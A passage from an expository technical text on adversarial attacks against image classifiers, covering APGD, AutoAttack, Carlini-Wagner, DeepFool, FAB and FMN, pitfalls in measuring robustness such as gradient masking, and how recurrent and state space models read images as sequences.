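3. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the step size and the best loss have both stayed the same since the last checkpoint.
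4. After halving the step size, continue from the image with the highest loss so far.

With 100 iterations, APGD's checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack searches the perturbation budget with large steps during the long first stretch, then refines the best image it has found during the later ones. It returns that image after the last iteration.

Croce and Hein also changed the loss. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and a computer eventually rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can cause this without changing a single prediction. Their replacement, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

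DLR = −(score of correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the scores are 5, 4 and 1, and the first class is correct, DLR is −1/4, and multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change it. DLR is positive when the prediction is wrong. A targeted version replaces the highest incorrect-class score with the target's score, and the third-highest score with the mean of the third- and fourth-highest.

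To compare the effects of the step rule and the loss, they attacked 43 networks trained to resist L∞ perturbations. The table gives average robust accuracy under APGD and under the fixed-step PGD variant that most often did best. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The margin loss is the negative of the margin.

| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
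| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered the average by 4 to 5.5 points, while the adaptive step lowered it by only 1 to 2. Results differed widely between networks. The margin loss was up to 21% worse than DLR on some networks and never more than 5% better.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in order and passes on only the images that have survived so far:

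- APGD-CE is one run of APGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR runs APGD on the targeted DLR loss, once for each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB is a minimum-norm attack, also run against nine wrong classes. It succeeds if the perturbation it finds fits within ε.
- Square is a black-box attack with up to 5,000 queries.

Each run of the first three attacks takes 100 iterations. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. The nine target classes include every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet.

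AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so results from different research groups are comparable. Croce and Hein tested it on more than 50 published networks with defences, and in all but two cases it produced lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. They recommend it as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

The amount of computation depends on the network, because images drop out once an attack on them succeeds. *Adversarial Frontiers* counts each forward or backward pass through the network as one query. By this count, AutoAttack used 192 queries per image for L∞ perturbations on a network with no robust accuracy, and 6,687 on one with 67.8% robust accuracy.

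### Attacks without gradients

A black-box attacker who can query the network can measure the effect of a pixel by changing it. In the two-value example, raising the first value by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, so its weight is 3. The attacker can estimate a whole gradient this way and then take the same steps as PGD. But for a 224×224 colour photograph, each gradient would take 150,529 queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel value. Practical attacks therefore change many pixels at once in random directions and average the results to get a rougher estimate.

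Random search uses no gradients. The attacker proposes a random change, queries the network, and keeps the change only if the margin falls. In Square, each change shifts the pixels in a randomly placed square to the edge of the L∞ budget, up or down in each colour channel. The squares start large and shrink over time. The attack stops when the class changes or the queries run out. Square can succeed on networks where misleading gradients stop the other three parts of AutoAttack.

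Some attackers can see only the predicted class. They can start from an image that the network assigns to a different class from the original, such as a photograph of something else, and move it towards the original until the prediction is about to change to the original's class. They then search along this decision boundary for points closer to the original. This gives an estimate of the minimum perturbation but usually requires many queries.

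### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Minimum-norm attacks have to balance two aims, keeping the perturbation small and changing the class. Szegedy and his co-authors had combined the two in one sum, with a constant to set their relative weight and the cross-entropy loss to measure progress towards the target class. Carlini and Wagner kept the sum but tried seven different measures of progress. The best was

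f(x′) = max(highest score among the other classes − score of the target class, 0)

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where the constant c sets the trade-off between the two terms. As *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains, f is zero once the target class has the highest score, so from then on the attack only reduces the distance to the original image.

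In the two-value example, the attack minimises a² + b² + c · max(0.8 − 3a − b, 0). For c up to 0.16, the solution is a = 1.5c and b = 0.5c, which leaves a score of 0.8 − 5c. With c = 0.1, the two values fall by 0.15 and 0.05, the score is still 0.3 and the attack fails. With c = 0.16, they fall by 0.24 and 0.08, which is the L2 minimum, and the score reaches 0. Raising c further does not change the solution.

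On a real network, a large c makes the search move towards the target class without regard to distance, which often produces a longer perturbation. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of binary search. Each round runs 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard optimisation method, for a total of 200,000 steps per image and target. In 70% of cases, the smallest working c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best they could find, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

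Carlini and Wagner keep the pixels in range by writing each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over w. They then round each pixel to one of the 256 stored levels. The perturbation is so precise that rounding can undo the attack. When that happens, they repair it by adjusting one pixel at a time.

On MNIST with random target classes, the attack succeeded on every image when f, its measure of progress, used the raw scores, but on only 44% when f used the softmax probabilities. Small changes to a confidently classified image hardly change these probabilities, so the search barely moves unless c is huge. That value is far too large near the boundary, where the probabilities change quickly.

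The other norms need different procedures. For L0, Carlini and Wagner run the L2 attack, freeze the least important pixel at its original value, and repeat until the attack fails. For L∞, they penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fit below it. Penalising only the largest change does not work well, because the search reduces the change to one pixel while the change to another grows. Their L0 and L2 attacks succeeded on every image they tested, with perturbations two to ten times smaller than those of the best earlier attacks.

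### DeepFool, FAB and FMN

Carlini and Wagner also describe DeepFool, an earlier and much cheaper attack for L2. It treats the network as linear around the current image and jumps to where the boundary would then be:

step = −g(x) · ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₂²

Here g is the margin over one wrong class, and DeepFool picks the class whose estimated boundary is closest. In the two-value example, one step gives the exact answer, (−0.24, −0.08). On a network with curved boundaries, DeepFool repeats the step from each new point until the predicted class changes.

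Stopping there can leave the perturbation larger than necessary. Suppose an image has a single pixel value t = 0.5 and the margin is 1 − t² (ignoring the valid pixel range). The boundary is at t = 1, so the minimum perturbation is 0.5. The margin at 0.5 is 0.75 and its slope is −1, so DeepFool jumps to 1.25. The class has changed, so DeepFool stops and returns a perturbation of 0.75. A new linear estimate at 1.25 would put the boundary at 1.025 and reduce the perturbation to 0.525.

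At each iteration, the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) makes a linear estimate of the decision boundary and finds the closest point on it that has valid pixel values. It moves towards that point while biasing the step towards the original image. Whenever the classifier mislabels the result, FAB records the distance from the original and moves part of the way back towards it. After a set number of iterations, it returns the smallest perturbation it has recorded. It works for the L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

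FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack, instead runs PGD-like steps under a changing budget. After each step, it projects the perturbation onto the current budget. If the network misclassifies the image, FMN shrinks the budget towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far. Otherwise, it enlarges the budget. These adjustments become smaller over time, and FMN returns the smallest successful perturbation it found. It works for all four norms. *Adversarial Frontiers* applies the same idea to APGD. The resulting minimum-norm attack, APGD-min, sets its first budget to the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient. In the two-value example, that would be 0.2 for L∞, which is already the minimum perturbation size.

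### The curve of success against size

A minimum-norm attack gives one size per image, and sorting these sizes gives the attack success rate at every budget. Suppose five correctly classified images have minimum L∞ perturbations of 0.4, 0.9, 1.5, 3.2 and 9.0 pixel levels. The table gives the share of these sizes that fit within each budget:

| Budget (pixel levels) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
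| Attack success rate | 40% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The median minimum perturbation is 1.5 levels. A fixed-budget attack at 8 levels would give only the 80% success rate, which would be the same if the four weaker images had minimums of 7 levels. Getting the curve from a fixed-budget attack requires a separate run at each budget.

Like any attack result, the measured curve is a lower bound on the true success rate. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image gives a curve that is at least as high at every perturbation size as the curve for any single attack.

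### Combining minimum-norm attacks

*Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) studies which minimum-norm attacks to combine when queries are limited. It uses seven attacks, including FMN and APGD-min, though not every attack supports every norm. Each run has up to 500 steps, or 1,000 queries per image. Extra runs start from random points or target the nine most likely wrong classes. The smallest perturbation that any run finds for each image defines the paper's "attack frontier".

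A selection procedure then builds a combination that uses fewer queries. At each step, it adds the queries that bring the combined curve closest to the frontier relative to the number added. The study used 30 networks with defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 test images each. The procedure chose its combinations on 17 of the networks, and the researchers tested them on the other 13, with totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

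The table compares the 12,000-query combinations with AutoAttack on those 13 networks. The middle columns give the number of networks on which the combination was at least as strong. The standard budgets are RobustBench's, plus an L2 budget of 3 for ImageNet and L1 budgets of 12 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNet.

| Norm | Whole curve | Standard budget | Mean robust accuracy at standard budget, relative to AutoAttack | AutoAttack's queries per image |
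|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower | 219–3,682 |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower | 372–7,006 |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher | 192–6,691 |

The combinations have a clear advantage in L2. On one ImageNet network, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. With only 4,000 queries, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks at the standard L2 budget.

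The L1 result is less impressive given the number of queries used. AutoAttack always needed fewer than 4,000 queries per image in L1, but the combination, with 4,000, matched or beat it on only two networks at the standard budget. In L∞, the norm most comparisons use, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at its own budget. However, the combinations produce the whole curve in one run, whereas AutoAttack needs a separate run for each point.

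The whole-curve comparison may slightly favour the combinations because the study ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true robust accuracy curve falls below those lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. In L∞ the two methods differ by less than one percentage point of the paper's frontier score on every held-out network, so the effect could matter.

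The curves of different networks can cross, so rankings depend on the budget. When the researchers ranked the networks by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at different L2 budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. With L∞ budgets, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places.

All seven attacks rely on gradients, so the curves can be misleading for networks whose gradients are uninformative. The paper acknowledges this and suggests adding black-box attacks. All of its networks also have defences, so the best combination could be different for ordinarily trained networks.

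### How concentrated L1 perturbations need to be

The two-value example suggests that L1 attacks should put all of their change where the gradient is largest. If no value may change by more than 0.25, the attacker must lower the first value by 0.25 and the second by 0.05, which raises the L1 size from 0.267 to 0.3. A cap of 0.2 raises the L1 size to 0.4, and a lower cap makes the attack impossible. Real images have thousands of values, and changing many of them may be nearly as effective as changing the best ones, so a cap could increase the L1 size much less.

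*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, from October 2026, measures how capping the change to each value affects the success of L1 attacks. The researchers ran L1 versions of APGD and FMN, along with SLIDE, a PGD attack that changes only the values with the largest gradients, on six ordinarily trained networks, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The main L1 budget was 4 for the CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet. For each of the 18 pairs of attack and network, they tried caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 and looked for the tightest one that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate.

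All 18 pairs met this standard with a cap of 32/255 or less. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success, while the largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%. On ImageNet, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 needed similar caps. The tightest cap for both was 4/255 with APGD and 8/255 with SLIDE. With FMN, it was 8/255 for ResNet-50 and 16/255 for ViT-B/16.

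The capped perturbations are still far from evenly spread. Spread evenly, an L1 budget of 20 would change each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture by only 0.03 of a pixel level. With a cap of 4/255, the attacker can still use the whole budget on about 1,275 values, less than 1% of the total. The paper also measures an effective number of changed values, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals the actual number when all the changes are equally large. For APGD on ResNet-50, this number rose from 215 without the cap to 1,770 with it, at the same L1 size. L1 attacks can therefore work without very large changes to single values, but the experiment does not show that they can work without concentrating the perturbation on a small share of the values.

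The attack has to account for the cap during its search. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, APGD succeeded on 92.2% of images when it projected onto both limits at every step, but on only 46.7% when it ran without the cap and the result was clipped to 16/255 afterwards. For FMN, the figures were 91.9% and 3.8%. FMN looks for perturbations that only just cross the decision boundary, so even slight clipping probably restores the correct class in most cases.

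Comparing capped with uncapped attacks also showed that uncapped attacks can miss perturbations that would succeed. APGD's success rate on ViT-B/16 was 63.5% without a cap but 78.75% with a cap of 32/255, even though the uncapped attack allows every perturbation that the capped one does. This affects the paper's own measure, since the 67.25% success rate with a cap of 4/255 is 106% of the uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate found.

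The quality of the search also affects comparisons between architectures. Without a cap, APGD succeeded on 89.0% of images with ResNet-50, so ViT-B/16 appeared to be 25.5 points harder to attack. Improving the search on ViT-B/16 alone narrows that gap by 15 points. A better search also raises the ResNet-50 figure, but by less. On a subset of 700 images, it rose from 88.7% without a cap to 92.7% with a cap of 64/255.

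Results were less consistent for networks trained on attacked images. On two transformers trained to resist L∞ perturbations, APGD fell short of the 95% standard at every cap tested, including 64/255. This training makes networks resistant to small changes to all pixels, so large changes to a few pixels may be the main remaining way to fool them. SLIDE kept its full success rate on the ImageNet transformer with a cap of 4/255, but that rate was only 6%, compared with 21% for uncapped APGD.

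## How success rates and perturbation sizes can mislead

True robust accuracy is accuracy under the worst perturbation within the size limit for each image. It cannot exceed accuracy on unaltered images, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. If a published robust accuracy is higher, the attack has missed perturbations that cause errors.

Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, report such a result for S4, a state space model that read MNIST digits one pixel at a time. They trained it on images perturbed by ten steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.3, then tested it in three ways:

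| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 53.26% |
| Perturbed by ten PGD steps | 99.92% |
| Perturbed by AutoAttack | 0.26% |

Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, the network misclassified 4,674 when they were unaltered but only 8 after PGD. At least 4,666 images were therefore misclassified before the attack and classified correctly after it. Each of these counts as a failed attack, although the attacker could have succeeded by leaving the image alone. If an image has to be classified correctly both with and without the PGD perturbation, accuracy drops from 99.92% to between 53.18% and 53.26%.

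Qi and colleagues suggest that handwritten digits contain too little information, so the network learned spurious features and overfitted to PGD attacks. They cite Schott and colleagues, but the MNIST network that Schott's group tested was weak only against attacks in norms other than L∞. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained that network on PGD attacks, and it classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 88% under the combined L∞ attacks at 0.3. Training on PGD images of digits therefore doesn't always cause the collapse seen in S4.

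Another possibility is that the perturbations revealed the correct label. PGD uses that label to compute each perturbation, so a network trained only on perturbed images might learn to recognise the label from the perturbation, and then do badly on unperturbed images. The three figures are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

The figures show that ten-step PGD is useless for measuring this network's robustness and that the network's true robust accuracy is at most 0.26%. They do not show that its gradients are misleading, because AutoAttack's gradient attacks may have found the perturbations. They also do not show that state space models are the cause. The other four designs in the paper follow the same pattern, but all of them contain a state space model, so the paper has no convolutional network or plain transformer for comparison.

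The choice of checkpoint doesn't explain the anomaly either. Qi and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy under ten-step PGD, which favours checkpoints where that attack fails. But the final checkpoint has similar accuracy, with 50.11% on unaltered images, 99.87% under PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

Passing the zero-perturbation check is weak evidence that an attack is strong. With a different form of adversarial training, the same S4 design scored 99.29% on unaltered digits, 99.11% under PGD and 89.01% under AutoAttack. The PGD result passes the check but overstates robust accuracy by at least ten points.

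### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients mislead or stall an attack although adversarial perturbations exist. It has several causes.

The cross-entropy gradient can round to zero, a problem called saturation that Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss to avoid. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 11 between its two scores, which gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.00002. Multiplying both scores by 10 lowers that probability to about 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

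Gradients can also vanish in long computations, because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this in defences that run a network repeatedly and feed its output back in. A recurrent network that reads a digit pixel by pixel also performs a long computation, with 784 steps. If every step shrinks the gradient to 90% of its size, the gradient for the first pixel is about 10⁻³⁶ of its original size. An L∞ attack can still work with this gradient because it uses only the sign, but an L2 attack will hardly change that pixel. At 85% per step, the factor is about 10⁻⁵⁵, which the computer stores as zero.

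A vanishing gradient may correctly indicate that the network's output doesn't depend on a pixel. The gradient hides a weakness only if a larger change to that pixel would affect the output.

A network that adds fresh noise each time it runs causes a different problem, because a gradient computed with one draw of the noise may be wrong for the next. Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over many draws. Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing the noise to a single value. If the attack still fails, the randomness is not the cause, and the attack is probably not working correctly.

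Some operations have no useful derivative. Rounding each pixel to black or white, for example, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues keep such an operation when computing the network's output but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Schott and colleagues used this kind of substitute on a convolutional network that rounds its input, and an iterative attack with an L2 limit of 1.5 reduced accuracy to 11%. When they instead estimated the gradient from small changes to the pixels, the same attack left accuracy at 50%. Small changes rarely push a pixel past the rounding threshold, so most of the estimated derivatives were probably zero.

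Masking was common among early defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on it. Their adapted attacks cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven and to 55% for the seventh. The two defences that did not rely on masking used adversarial training.

### Checking whether an attack is strong enough

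Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues list symptoms of a failing attack. The main checks are:

- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. For an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually need up to 100 or 1,000 steps, though one network needed a million. Carlini's group also suggests at least ten random starting points.
- An iterative attack should beat a single step.
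- Success should rise with the budget and reach 100% when the budget is unlimited. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no network can do better than giving one fixed answer.
- Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones, either on average or on more than a few individual images. Random sampling should not find perturbations that gradient attacks miss, even with 100,000 tries.
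- The test should include attacks that the network did not meet in training. The S4 experiment used ten-step PGD for both training and testing, and only AutoAttack exposed the problem.
- Someone should try to defeat the particular network, by asking why standard attacks might fail on it and changing the loss or the gradient accordingly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) does this for thirteen defences, starting from each one's paper and source code.

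Carlini and colleagues warn that these checks are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a completely ineffective defence could pass them all.

A network can also pass checks for gradient masking in one norm and fail in another. According to Athalye and colleagues, Madry's group had run all the relevant checks on its adversarially trained networks, and the gradients did not appear to be masked. These networks were trained for L∞, but Madry's group had also reported a median L2 perturbation above 5 for the MNIST network. When Schott and colleagues attacked that network in L2, an iterative gradient attack gave a median of 4.8, while the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class, gave 1.4.

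All these checks look for signs of failure when it is unknown whether a perturbation exists. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) removes that uncertainty by turning the network into a two-class classifier that is guaranteed to have adversarial perturbations. If an attack can't find them, it is too weak. An attack that does find them could still be too weak for the original network, whose perturbations may be harder to find.

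### One attack can be strong on one network and weak on another

An attack's strength can depend on the network, so running the same attack on every architecture can give an unfair comparison. Schott and colleagues compared Madry's MNIST network with their own design, Binary ABS, which rounds each pixel to black or white and compares the image with a learned model of each digit. The table gives accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5, with the median perturbation size in brackets.

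| Attack | Madry's network | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 37% (1.4) | 91% (6.0) |
| DeepFool with estimated gradients | 90% (5.1) | 41% (1.4) |
| Best of all L2 attacks on each image | 35% (1.4) | 39% (1.3) |

Binary ABS looks far more robust than the other network under the first attack and far less robust under the second. When each image is scored by the smallest perturbation from any attack, the two networks are almost equally robust. Carlini and colleagues recommend this image-by-image minimum because it removes conflicting results in which each network resists a different attack better.

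*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results. It also found five programming errors. Its software stops each attack after a fixed total number of forward and backward passes through the network, because one "step" may take one pass in one attack and two or more in another. The software also keeps the best perturbation found, whereas many implementations return the last one.

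Cinà and colleagues score each attack by comparing its curve of robust accuracy with the curve from all the attacks combined:

optimality = (ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the combined curve)

Here ρ is accuracy without attack, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combined attacks leave no image correctly classified. If ρ is 0.8, ε₀ is 10 pixel levels, and the two areas are 3.2 and 2.4, the score is 4.8/5.6, or 0.86. An attack scores 1 if it always finds the smallest known perturbation. If an attack scores 0.95 on one architecture and 0.6 on another, part of any difference in measured robustness comes from the attack. The score does not account for perturbations that every attack in the collection missed.

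### Which images count

Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, network A classifies 950 correctly without attack and 380 under attack, while network B classifies 700 and 350.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 38% | 35% |
| Attack success, correctly classified images only | 60% | 50% |
| Attack success, all images | 62% | 65% |

If the success rate counts only images that were classified correctly before the attack, one classifier can look harder to attack than another and still get fewer images right under attack, because its accuracy was lower to begin with. Cinà and colleagues count all images, so their success rate at a perturbation budget of zero is the ordinary error rate.

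A network can have an attack success rate of 0% and still be useless as a classifier. One fast training method in the S4 study left every network at 11.35% accuracy on MNIST, with and without attack. This is the share of 1s in the test set, so the networks presumably classified every image as a 1. No perturbation changes such a network's answer, so attacks on it never succeed.

One remedy is to attack only the images that all the networks classify correctly. Every network then starts at 100% accuracy, but these images are probably easier than average, and adding a network to the comparison can change which ones remain. Studies therefore still need to report ordinary accuracy.

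### Which pixels ε refers to

Most image classifiers rescale their input by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.225 for ImageNet photographs. If an attack applies a budget of 8/255 after this step, the original pixels change by at most 1.8/255, less than a quarter of the stated budget. This can easily happen by accident when one network's code does the rescaling internally and another's expects rescaled images.

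L2 sizes can also mislead, because papers may normalise them differently. Athalye and colleagues normalise L2 distance by the number of pixels, so their ImageNet budget of 0.005 cannot be compared directly with RobustBench's unnormalised CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

Image resolution can affect the measured perturbation size even when the units are the same. Suppose one network takes 112×112 images, and a second version takes 224×224 images and first averages each 2×2 block of pixels. The smallest perturbation that produces a given change after averaging makes that same change to all four pixels in a block. The minimum L∞ perturbation therefore stays the same, but the minimum L2 perturbation doubles (ignoring the limits on pixel values). The second version looks twice as robust in L2, although its classifying layers are identical.

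### Averages that leave out failures

Researchers sometimes report the mean size of successful perturbations only. Suppose an attack searches up to 16 pixel levels on ten images that two networks both classify correctly, and finds these minimum L∞ perturbations:

| | Sizes found (pixel levels) | Failures | Success rate | Mean of successes | Median, failures counted as larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
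| Network A | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10 | 0 | 100% | 6.6 | 7 |
| Network B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 11 | 4 | 60% | 5.0 | 10 |

The attack succeeds less often on B, yet B has the smaller mean perturbation size because the mean excludes the four images on which the attack failed. The median can include these images without their exact sizes, as long as we assume they are larger than any size found. With them included, the median is 10 levels for B and 7 for A. If more than half the attacks had failed, we would know only that the median was above 16 levels.

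The median still doesn't show how the success rate changes with the perturbation budget. At a budget of 4 levels, the attack fools B on four images and A on two. At 8 levels, it fools B on four and A on eight. Only the full curve of success rate against budget shows that B is easier to fool than A with small perturbations but harder to fool with larger ones.

Counting a failed attack as a large perturbation also favors models that mask their gradients, because an image on which the attack failed then looks the same as a robust one. This is why Carlini and colleagues say that an attack without a size limit should succeed on every image. If it does, no image is left out, and the mean perturbation size becomes meaningful too.

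Schott and colleagues assign failed attacks an infinite perturbation size and already misclassified images a size of zero, so their median perturbation size is not very informative for inaccurate networks. The S4 network misclassified 46.74% of unaltered digits, so its median would depend on the most easily attacked 6% of the digits it classified correctly. The median is zero for any network with an accuracy below 50% on unaltered images.

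Comparing networks at a single budget also introduces bias, especially if one of them was trained at that budget. Madry's MNIST network was trained for an L∞ budget of 0.3, where its accuracy under attack was 88%, compared with 77% for Binary ABS. But the median perturbation needed to fool it was 0.34, compared with 0.44 for Binary ABS, and Schott and colleagues found that a budget of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS. *Adversarial Frontiers* avoids choosing a budget by measuring how far each network's robust accuracy falls below the best in the study across the whole range of perturbation sizes. A network's score therefore depends on which other networks are in the study.

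### What a fair comparison between architectures needs

Using the same number of steps or queries is a fair way to compare attacks, but not necessarily networks. If an attack needs 100 steps to converge on a convolutional network and 1,000 on a recurrent one, stopping both runs at 100 makes the recurrent network look more robust than it is. When comparing networks, each attack should run on each network until more steps and restarts no longer help.

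A comparison should keep the following the same for every architecture:

- the training data and training method, including any adversarial training
- the test images, and the rule for images that a network already misclassifies
- the norm, the budgets, and the pixel scale and resolution at which they apply
- the attacker's knowledge and goal
- the set of attacks and their implementations, with adaptations where an architecture needs them

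It should also report:

- ordinary accuracy
- robust accuracy over a range of budgets, using the strongest attack on each image
- the number of failed attacks, and how any average treats them
- the number of steps and restarts, with evidence that more would not have helped
- the result of at least one black-box attack, image by image

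## How an image is fed to a network as a sequence

A recurrent network or state space model reads an image as a list of vectors x(1), x(2), …, x(T), one per step. There are three common ways to turn a 28×28 MNIST digit into such a list:

- Row reading takes 28 steps of 28 values, from the top row to the bottom.
- Pixel reading takes 784 steps of one value, from the top left corner to the bottom right.
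- Permuted pixel reading also takes 784 steps of one value, but in a random order that researchers draw once and then use for every image.

All three orders contain the same 784 numbers, so the order the network uses does not change the size of an image perturbation in any norm.

A 32×32 CIFAR-10 image read one pixel at a time becomes 1,024 steps of three values, one for each colour. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021), which introduced S4, also tests reading each colour value as a separate step, which makes 3,072 steps. A 224×224 photograph would take 50,176 steps at one pixel per step, so networks for photographs usually read patches instead. Cutting the photograph into 16×16 squares gives 196 patches, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values. The network turns each patch into a token by multiplying it by a learned matrix and adding a vector that encodes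 the patch's position.

### The recurrence and its gates

The simplest recurrent network, often called a vanilla RNN, updates its hidden state h like this:

h(t) = tanh(Uh(t−1) + Wx(t) + b)

The state is a list of n numbers that starts at zero. W brings in the new input, U carries over the old state, and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. U, W and b are the same at every step. After the last step, a classification layer turns the final state into one score per class:

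scores = Vh(T) + a

*Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input* (Liu, Amini and colleagues, 2022) uses this standard arrangement. The classification layer receives only the final state h(T), so the n numbers in that state must hold all the information needed to classify the image.

With 128 hidden units and row reading, the recurrence has 20,096 weights and constants and the classification layer has 1,290, for a total of 21,386. Pixel reading needs only 17,930 because W has one column instead of 28. But the network applies the recurrence 784 times instead of 28, and the effect of early inputs tends to fade over those steps. For example, in a single hidden unit with U = 0.9, W = 1 and b = 0, an input of 0.5 followed by zeros gives states of 0.46, 0.39 and 0.34.

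An LSTM stores information in a separate memory cell m(t) and controls it with three gates. *A comparison of LSTM and GRU networks for learning symbolic sequences* (2021) gives the equations in full. In the notation used here, the forget gate is

f(t) = σ(U_f h(t−1) + W_f x(t) + b_f)

where σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The input gate i(t) and output gate o(t) have the same form with their own weights. A candidate m̃(t) has that form too, but with tanh in place of σ. The updates are then

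m(t) = f(t) ⊙ m(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ m̃(t)

h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(m(t))

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory survives, the input gate how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate how much of the memory shows in the hidden state. With the forget gate at 1 and the input gate at 0, the cell keeps its value indefinitely. Long sequences need a forget gate very close to 1. At 0.99, a stored value keeps 75% of its size over 28 steps but only 0.04% over 784. At 0.999, it keeps 46% over 784 steps.

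A GRU has no separate memory cell and only two gates:

h(t) = (1 − u(t)) ⊙ h(t−1) + u(t) ⊙ h̃(t)

h̃(t) = tanh(U(r(t) ⊙ h(t−1)) + Wx(t) + b)

The update gate u replaces part of the old state with the candidate h̃, and the reset gate r sets how much of the old state goes into that candidate. For the same n, a GRU's recurrence has three times as many weights as a vanilla tanh network's, and an LSTM's has four times as many. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014) compared the three on music and speech and found that both gated designs clearly beat the tanh network, with no clear winner between them.

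### What the order does to distance

The order determines how many steps separate two neighbouring pixels or patches:

| Sequence | Steps | Values per step | Horizontal neighbours | Vertical neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rows | 28 | 28 | same step | 1 step apart |
| MNIST, pixels | 784 | 1 | 1 step apart | 28 steps apart |
| MNIST, permuted pixels | 784 | 1 | about 262 on average | about 262 on average |
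| CIFAR-10, pixels | 1,024 | 3 | 1 step apart | 32 steps apart |
| 224×224 photograph, 16×16 patches | 196 | 768 | 1 step apart | 14 steps apart |

A handwritten 1 might be a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall. In row reading, the stroke appears at about the same position in 20 successive vectors. In pixel reading, it is a series of short pulses 28 steps apart, and the network has to learn that this spacing means "directly below". Pixel reading also puts the last pixel of each row one step before the first pixel of the next, although they lie at opposite edges of the image. If the bottom four rows are blank, the network has to retain information about the digit through 112 blank steps.

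### Accuracy on unaltered digits

In *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015) introduced pixel reading of MNIST, with and without the permutation, as a test of long-range memory. They call it a toy problem, but their tanh networks failed at it. Their IRNN uses ReLU instead of tanh and starts training with U equal to the identity matrix, so the network at first copies its state from step to step.

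Reading an image row by row is much easier. *Training Recurrent Neural Networks against Noisy Computations during Inference* (Qin and Vucinic, 2018) uses this method with a vanilla network and an LSTM. *Robust Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks in Presence of Exogenous Noise* (Amini, Liu and Motee, 2021) uses it with a small ReLU network. The table gives the accuracies without noise. The rounded parameter counts are calculated from the layer sizes.

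| Network | Order | Hidden units | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network (Amini and colleagues) | rows | 60 | about 6,000 | 98.03% at best |
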